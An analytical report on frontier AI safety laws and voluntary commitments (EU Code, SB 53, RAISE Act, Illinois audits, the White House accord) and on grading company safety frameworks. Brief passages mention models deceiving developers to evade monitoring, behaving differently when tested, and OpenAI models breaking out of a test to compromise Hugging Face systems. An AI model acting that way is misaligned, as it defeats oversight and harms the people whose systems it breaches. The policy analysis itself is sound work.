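For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine in the EU is $3 billion. In California it is $1 million per violation, equal to about five minutes of that company's turnover. Such a company probably worries more about a public lawsuit over safety than about a fine of that size.

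### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely, including on the revenue threshold and what a framework must contain. It applies from 1 January 2027.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York does not require developers to hire an auditor. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Illinois's later audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law".

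### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the exception, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an audit of the company's compliance but does not require the auditor to test a model. DLA Piper (2026) calls these audits of AI models, which could mislead a reader.

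The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. Because that section requires a company to follow its own framework, the auditor must check both that the framework covers the ten required matters and that the company followed it. The auditor's remit does not include judging whether the framework is any good.

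The law gives the auditor access to all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company published. But the company can require her to read sensitive documents on its premises, restrict her notes and stop her from taking copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, although the law does not create a body to accredit auditors.

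The auditor's signed report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and give any recommendations. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also list the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the method they used and the kinds of information they saw. These last items are the most useful to an outside reader because they show how thorough the audit was.

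Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it redacted and why. The law entitles the two state bodies only to the redacted copy, so the attorney general might learn that the auditor found a deviation but not what it was.

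A company that fails to get an audit or follow its framework faces a maximum fine of $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. The attorney general enforces the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

This design creates an awkward incentive, because the company picks and pays the auditor whose published findings could be used to fine it. A developer that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the next year. Financial auditing has long had the same problem, and manages it with professional licences, standards and inspectors who check the auditors. Illinois has so far adopted only the rules on fees and financial interests, plus a general instruction to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards and practices exist for financial accounts, but auditors still have to work out what they are for frontier AI safety.

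The law also sets no deadline for finishing the first report. A company must retain an auditor annually from January 2028, so a fair guess is that the first report will be finished in 2028 or early 2029.

A developer can comply with the Illinois law by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent and that requires independent audits. The White House accord would almost certainly not qualify, because it is voluntary and has no scheme for reporting incidents to the government. Congress could also override the state laws, which it has tried and failed to do before.

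### Which states have laid the ground for audits

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that California, Illinois and Virginia have laid the foundation for outside audits of frontier models. New York, one of the three states with frontier AI laws, is not on its list.

The claim is fair on a loose reading of "foundation". Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend a bill, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027. In California, the group cites two measures from this year. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits.

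These three measures address who may audit and by what rules, but none requires a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois does require this, though its law settles neither question. If California's working groups produce a usable standard before 2028, an auditor in Illinois could adopt it, because the Illinois law refers to best practices without specifying whose. The states could together end up with a complete audit system without having planned one.

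### Carnegie's advice on making the laws work

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November study of SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026), explains why California chose disclosure over stricter rules. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad policies, and those who wait may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 is meant to address this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish their reasons for it, and lets public bodies check their claims.

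The study calls the law a first step and recommends that California do three further things:

- strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models and assess companies;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities rise very fast.

It also singles out choices officials will have to make early, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

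The advice on incidents addresses a gap in the state template, which counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether any of these definitions would cover one of the most serious AI incidents so far, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

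The first recommendation matters most for audits. To verify what companies do, SB 53 relies mostly on documents the companies write, protected whistleblowers and an attorney general willing to sue. Without skilled outsiders, the state has little way of knowing whether a published framework describes what happens inside the company.

The study's writers are well informed partly because they work in the field. One has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, and a third works at Transluce, which evaluates models and would benefit from greater demand for outside evaluation. The recommendation is still sound, because even people who want lighter rules need someone competent to check compliance.

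### The June 2026 executive order

Federal policy has focused more on the models than on the frameworks. EY reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers on 5 May 2026. The agreements would let the center examine new models before release.

President Trump was due to extend this approach by executive order later that month. The draft order would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. According to PPC Land, Trump held off after the industry and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected. Fortune (2026) reports that he cancelled the signing event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

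A revised order signed in early June cut the review period to 30 days and kept the review voluntary. Developers that take part give officials an early look at their models. The order sets no requirements for safety frameworks and does not require developers to hire an auditor.

A month is enough time to run a good set of tests, especially if the government's staff have prepared them in advance, but it would be a short time to study a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

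### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which addresses the companies' internal controls. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and Trump published it on Truth Social.

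Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and after release. Its controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
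3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were notably absent, though both had signed the EU's Code, which Meta had refused to sign. Whether a company signs one set of commitments is therefore a poor guide to whether it will sign another.

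The structure is sensible, and large banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but the third layer is vague. Under the accord, an "auditor or evaluator" could be a firm that examines a year of records or a small team that tests one model for a week. The accord also gives no criterion for deciding whether the controls are "working". None of the four layers includes a check on whether the company followed its published safety framework.

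The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually supply the missing criteria. For now, each company and its auditor must agree on what the auditor will check, so two companies could both announce successful audits in 2027 after very different examinations.

The accord creates no legal obligations. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency best placed to act on a broken public promise, since it can sue companies for deceptive claims and has often done so over privacy policies.

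State law offers some indirect enforcement. A signatory would break no law merely by never hiring an auditor, but if it falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risks, California's attorney general could sue it for making a misleading statement about how it manages those risks.

Critics thought the accord far too weak. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". That description is fair at least on timing, since Congress is deadlocked on AI legislation and Illinois's audit requirement is more than a year away.

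### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan gives the list from the White House's statement:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
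| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, a company hires its auditor a month before it has to have the standards she would check it against. The early start may be meant to let her help spot gaps in the draft standards. But if she helps to write them, she will later be judging work that is partly her own, which auditors in other fields try to avoid.

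The last commitment is also weaker than the others, because the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. Even if they hold it, the committee will have little to review by the end of January, because the controls may exist only as a roadmap and an auditor hired at the end of December will have had about four weeks to work.

The engagement terms are therefore worth checking first in January: which auditor each company hired, what the auditor may see, whom they report to and whether they may publish. A company can meet the December deadline without disclosing any of these.

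### The United Kingdom's plan

The British government helped launch the Seoul commitments in 2024 and has kept to a voluntary approach since. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies their safeguards, with the developers' cooperation. In October 2026 the Institute set out a plan to develop technical best practice for frontier AI, which it does not seek to make mandatory. The plan does not require anyone to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and it carries no penalties.

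British guidance could still acquire some legal force abroad. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practice. If the Institute published a precise method for testing safeguards, and leading companies wrote into their frameworks that they used it, California could fine any of those companies that didn't use it. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the Institute also has experience of testing several rival companies' models without belonging to any of them.

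### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What the framework must contain | Standards | Outside audit | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations; the Code binds its signatories | Risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts and responsibilities | Code serves until a European standard exists | No, but outside evaluation of models, with two exceptions | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
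| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Approach to ten matters, including thresholds, mitigations and internal use | Must describe how it incorporates them | No | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Close to California's list | As in California | No | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
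| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | Same ten matters | As in California | Yes, every year | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| US executive order | Developers that choose to take part | Nothing; it concerns review of models | Sets none for frameworks | No | None | June 2026 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Nothing; it concerns internal controls | Companies to develop them together | Promised, by an auditor or evaluator | None | Signed September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 |
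| UK AI Security Institute plan | Developers that choose to follow it | Nothing compulsory | Institute to develop technical best practice | No | None | Announced October 2026 |

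## How a company's framework is matched to a standard clause by clause

An auditor needs a mapping of the company's framework to the standard before starting work. The mapping shows which of the company's promises to check and which of the standard's requirements the company has made no promise about.

### The method

1. Split the standard into single requirements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires risk tiers that depend on what a model can do, that are measurable, and that include at least one tier the model has not reached. A company could pass two of these tests and fail the other, and a single grade would hide which one it failed.
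2. Find the company's matching passage. This means reading for meaning, in every document the company has published on the subject.
3. Grade the match. It is full if the passage commits the company to everything in the requirement, and partial if it covers only some of it or commits the company weakly. It is absent if no passage covers the requirement, and contradictory if the company's text allows something the requirement forbids.
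4. Note the evidence that would show the company carried out the clause, such as a decision record dated before a release. If nobody can think of any such evidence, an auditor cannot check the clause, however well it matches.
5. Record the version and date of both texts. The Code helps here, because signatories must give every update a version number, a date and a changelog. METR's *Published company policies* also keeps an index of old and new versions.

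If a clause is absent from the company's framework, the company can fill the gap by publishing another document, but it can remove a contradiction only by changing the framework's text.

Searching for keywords can produce false matches. For example, in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, set measures of the Code beside passages from company frameworks. One measure requires a signatory to make somebody, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk processes are adequate. Under that measure, the institute listed passages from Anthropic and OpenAI about audits of security controls. A security audit could find nothing wrong at a company that never tests its models for dangerous abilities, so a strict mapper would grade those passages as partial matches at best.

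### A worked example: which risks are acceptable

The Code requires a signatory to "describe and justify" how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk but must set out its method in advance. It must explain how the tiers for the four compulsory risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation) lead to a decision, and include a safety margin.

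The table maps six requirements on acceptable risk to one current document from each company. For OpenAI this is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly as a public summary of its framework for the EU. For Anthropic it is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main policy. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document with its own tiers, which the grades in its column don't cover.

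| Requirement of the Code | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set tiers, based on what a model can do, for all four risks | Partial. Has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage by "misaligned AI systems", but none for cyberattacks or manipulation | Partial. Has three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory" | Full. Has at least one level for each risk, though it calls the one for manipulation "exploratory" |
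| Make the tiers measurable | Partial. Automated research has a cost test ("within a factor of 5"), but the first weapons threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" | Partial. Tests have "pre-determined" performance levels, but the document does not give them | Partial. The weapons level depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure for "severe" |
| Explain how the tiers decide whether each risk is acceptable | Partial. Reports discuss which thresholds a model has crossed, then whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", with no limit set in advance | Partial. OpenAI will "review the risk tiers", but does not link any tier to a limit on the remaining risk | Partial. A model below every level is acceptable. One above a level is acceptable once safeguards bring the risk "to an acceptable level", which is circular |
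| Explain how it judges the overall risk | Partial. Promises "an overall risk assessment" but no criterion for accepting the result | Absent. Describes no way of combining the separate risks | Absent. Its conditions apply to one capability level at a time |
| Leave a safety margin | Absent. Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer in 2024, on the grounds that the science was "not currently mature enough" to set a precise one | Partial. Promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no size | Partial. "Alert thresholds" give early warning, but the assessment only "could" allow for safeguards failing |
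| Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Absent. Executives decide, and the policy promises delay only in certain competitive situations | Full. If the risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" without more safeguards, and approval for further development also depends on acceptable risk | Partial. Applies to outside releases, but for misuse the check on safeguards is "required only for external deployment" |

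Only two of the eighteen grades are full. This does not show that the companies are breaking the Code, because signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework, which may contain more than the public text. The Code is also demanding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

Some of the grades are debatable. Anthropic's policy allows it to go ahead with a model while acknowledging that the model poses "significant risks in absolute terms". A mapper who takes "acceptable" to mean low absolute risk would grade the last row "contradictory". But the Code leaves the criteria to the company, and Anthropic could argue that a risk is acceptable if the benefits outweigh it. I have no clause to that effect, however, so "absent" is the fairer grade.

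Google DeepMind can reasonably defend the approach that earned it a partial grade in the same row. Outsiders can't misuse a model without access to it, so protecting the model against theft may be enough while it stays inside the company. But the Code covers development and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's full grade means less than it appears to, because OpenAI also decides what counts as acceptable and has published no limit.

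The table omits the requirement for an unreached tier because nobody can grade it from the text alone. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, which appears to describe much the same abilities as that top tier. If so, OpenAI needs a fourth cyber tier to satisfy the Code, and a full match in May would have failed by September without any change to either text.

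The evidence to ask for differs by company:

- For OpenAI, an auditor would want the list of performance levels, with proof that staff fixed them before running the tests.
- For Anthropic, she would want the approved risk report and the internal feedback that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received with it.
- For Google DeepMind, she would want every change to the alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company may respond by moving the threshold, provided it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That could be a sensible correction to a badly set alarm or a way of silencing a good one, and only the dated reasons would show which.

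### The mappings that exist

METR's Common Elements compares company policies with one another. In the August 2024 edition, METR quoted passages to show how each company had expanded on the broad aims of the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, the comparison had grown to cover twelve companies. It helps anyone drafting a policy or checking how several developers handle the same subject. But because it starts from what the policies share, it is poorly suited to finding what they all lack.

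METR has also started from the standard and written a framework to fit it. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is the policy of an imaginary developer. METR placed it in the public domain, so companies can copy its wording. The November version has a key that marks whether a passage comes from the Code's list of required contents, from its broader duty to describe risk management, from California's SB 53 or from elsewhere, such as best practice. A company that adopted the text would already have much of its mapping done.

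In the August version of the sample, METR also set a measurable cyber tier, which a model reaches when it has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Testers could still disagree about which challenges to use, but they would have far less to disagree about than with "severe scale". For manipulation, METR left only a note that the developer should define a measurable tier. OpenAI has not defined one either, which suggests that the difficulty is partly scientific and not just reluctance.

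METR warned that the sample document may not fully comply with the Code or SB 53, and said it did not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

Outsiders have also made direct mappings. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matches companies' practices to the Code's safety and security measures. The Future of Life Institute's tables cover eight companies and record the version and date of each framework. The institute found no public framework for three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A companion table, the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), does the same for safeguards.

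Even a careful table can mix versions of a framework. The institute's column for Google DeepMind is headed version 3.0, but several entries are labelled as coming from version 2.0. Those entries name the bodies that review the company's decisions, such as its AGI Safety Council. Anyone who relied on them today would think the current framework names a body that it no longer mentions.

Companies have also published documents that map their own practices to the law. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to give such details. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, including some risks that have no threshold in the Responsible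 Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the framework as its means of complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that reflects its view of best practice.

The headings of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follow the Code closely, including "systemic risk acceptance determination", so the matching passages are easy to find. Google DeepMind has instead put similar language into its main framework. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version 3.0 would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and version 3.1 has a section on them.

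These documents are the best place to start a mapping, but the companies wrote them to show that they comply. When a heading repeats the Code's words, a mapper should use it to find the relevant passage and grade only the commitment made there.

### Why matches fail

Two companies' thresholds can cover the same subject but describe different abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for models that can replace their own AI researchers. Anthropic's includes models that could do so at up to five times the cost of the staff, while Google DeepMind's requires "approximately comparable" costs. A model that could do the work at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost test but probably not Google DeepMind's, so it would be misleading to record only that each company "has an automation threshold".

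The biological thresholds differ in their baselines and in what the attacker must achieve. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's middle tier concerns creating a known biological or chemical threat, whereas Anthropic's threshold also requires the attacker to be able to deploy it. A model that helped a student make a dangerous agent, but not spread it, could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

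Definitions of harm can differ just as much. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed a hundred people could be catastrophic under California's law but not under Anthropic's policy. Matching the two documents on that phrase alone would make the policy look broader than it is.

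Words such as "appropriate" cause a different problem because they match easily but specify little. The Code requires a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk", and OpenAI promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins". The standard is as vague as the company's commitment, so an auditor could not tell from either text whether a given margin was too small. A mapper can only grade the match as partial and ask for the internal document that gives the number, if one exists.

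*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes the related argument that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure the company must be that they work, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". This conclusion goes somewhat too far, since OpenAI does promise to halt development in some circumstances. But the criticism of the safeguards sections is right, because a company could keep a promise to install a filter even if the filter worked badly.

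Some clauses commit a company to a process when the standard requires a result. Anthropic's current policy requires it to explain in each risk report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, but the Code forbids a company from going ahead unless it has found the risks acceptable. Process commitments cannot replace such a limit, but they are still useful to an auditor, who can check a publication date much more easily than a judgment about risk.

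Reviewers can also miss commitments when a company keeps its legal documents separate from its main policy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying these risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and thought OpenAI should still act even if society also needed to respond. Because of the Code, OpenAI covers manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework and argues there that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which become visible in how accounts behave. But manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, and the Code allows a substitute for tiers only for other risks, so OpenAI would still need tiers for manipulation even if its argument is good.

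The separation also affects which promises a state can enforce. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one it must follow under SB 53, but its rule on halting development of Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework requires acceptable risk before further development is approved, but it does not repeat that rule. If OpenAI broke the rule, California might have difficulty treating this as a violation of the designated framework. A mapping should therefore record which document contains each promise and which law, if any, requires the company to keep it.

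### What a rewrite does to a mapping

A mapping can quickly go out of date when a company revises its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version publicly committed Anthropic, regardless of what other developers did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The new version instead separates the company's plans from its industry-wide recommendations.

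Anthropic also stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels. It now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but doesn't specify how. The policy replaces the old limits with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. When it announced the change, it presented it as keeping what had worked over two years and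 making its decisions more transparent.

The case against the rewrite starts with its timing, because Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise before any rival had forced it to choose. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The promises that replaced it are also easy to escape. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor about to have one can show its risks are contained, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. One careless competitor near the frontier would be enough to release Anthropic from both promises, even though a delay would be most valuable in a close race with such a competitor.

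The change leaves an auditor with less to enforce, even though Anthropic's argument about races is coherent. She can no longer find Anthropic in breach of this policy merely for releasing a model whose risks it had failed to reduce to an acceptable level. Anthropic's defenders could fairly answer that a promise nobody expects a company to keep under pressure is worth little, and that withdrawing it early is more honest. The policy also lets Anthropic pause in cases these promises do not cover.

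The auditor gets more procedures to check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. These promises are clear, and most include a number or a date.

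The Future of Life Institute's table used version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. Comparing that version with the current one shows how unevenly a mapping ages:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Effect on the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for going ahead | Safeguards must keep risks below acceptable levels | Executives decide after weighing risks and benefits | A match with the Code that was close to full becomes absent |
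| Reports on models | Capability and safeguards reports | Risk reports every three to six months | The match survives but needs a new passage and a new grade |
| Notice to the US government | Required when a model needed more than the second level of protection | No such clause | The matched passage has gone |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | About once a year | The match survives |

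A mapper could miss small changes when the labels stay the same. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the name "ASL-3" for a set of security protections but excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats those protections had to withstand. A table that recorded only "requires ASL-3 security" would have looked correct before and after the change, even though the commitment had become weaker.

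Anthropic then revised the new policy four times in less than five months. It changed the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. A mapping made in March would have been out of date on two of the four thresholds by the summer. A mapper can use the changelog to see which clauses to recheck after these later revisions. The entry for version 3.0, however, describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary, so she would have to map that version from scratch.

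Because Anthropic keeps its legal promises in a separate document, it can rewrite its voluntary policy without affecting mappings of its compliance framework. Old mappings remain useful for earlier releases, such as any from January 2026, when version 2.2 was in force.

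## How well the published frameworks score against common criteria

The published frameworks score poorly. In the most detailed study, the best of twelve frameworks earned 34%, and the highest framework grade in the other main comparison was a B-. Both groups of graders found few measurable limits on risk and little independent checking. They agree less on how the companies rank, and a gap of a few points between two companies means very little.

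### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The detailed study is the one by Stelling and colleagues of SaferAI, a French nonprofit. They scored the frameworks that were public in October 2025. With twelve companies and 65 criteria, that meant 780 separate judgements. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, which covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how each could lead to harm;
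- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures whether a model is near that limit;
- risk treatment, which covers its safeguards and how it checks that they work;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework gets one of seven scores on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely mentions it, and 25% if it gives limited information. It gets 50% for adequate information with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard.

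| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
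| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best existing clause on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Companies did best on procedures. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic received the only 100% in the study, for stating how often it would test its models, measured by both time and computing power. Amazon scored 74% on protecting models against theft, with nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. xAI scored zero on the same subject, having written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

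Companies scored lowest on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored 10% or less. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a team for this work, but its current framework does not mention it. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

No company states the highest probability of a given amount of harm that it will accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

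Some of these low scores are easier to excuse than others. A company that published a probability of catastrophe might be guessing. But a company doesn't need new science to promise that it won't interfere with what outside evaluators write, and all twelve companies scored zero on that criterion.

Making that promise would add less than 0.2 points out of 100 to a company's total under the study's weights, while a full commitment to outside audits would add 2.5. The researchers set the weights by their own view of what matters for managing risk. Someone who cared mainly about audits would give the promise far more weight, because without it a company can suppress an unwelcome report and still comply with its framework.

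### What copying the best clauses would achieve

A company that adopted the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would gain most in governance, where it would score 75% against a median of 20%. In risk analysis it would score only 39%.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve governance mostly by adopting existing practices, while risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet. That seems right. Banks have had risk committees for decades, yet only G42 of the twelve companies described a dedicated one at management level. By contrast, no framework sets a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks on a filter that may succeed.

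The 54% is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also tends to select scores on which the graders were too generous. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best clause came from a company outside the five that the study treats as the leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company with a weaker model can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

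Two companies lost points on several criteria by revising their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" show unredacted documents to vetted outsiders. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the revised version refers only to "historical rates". The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

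### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

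Unlike SaferAI's researchers, each expert on the panel graded only areas within their expertise, gave a single letter grade for each area and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

The table shows the panel's framework grades alongside the SaferAI totals for the five companies in both studies. It also shows the panel's risk assessment grades, which cover the testing that companies have actually done.

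| Company | Framework, Stelling and colleagues | Framework, Future of Life Institute | Risk assessment, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

The other four companies have published no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F for this, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams, so their grades are not comparable with xAI's D, which was for a published framework.

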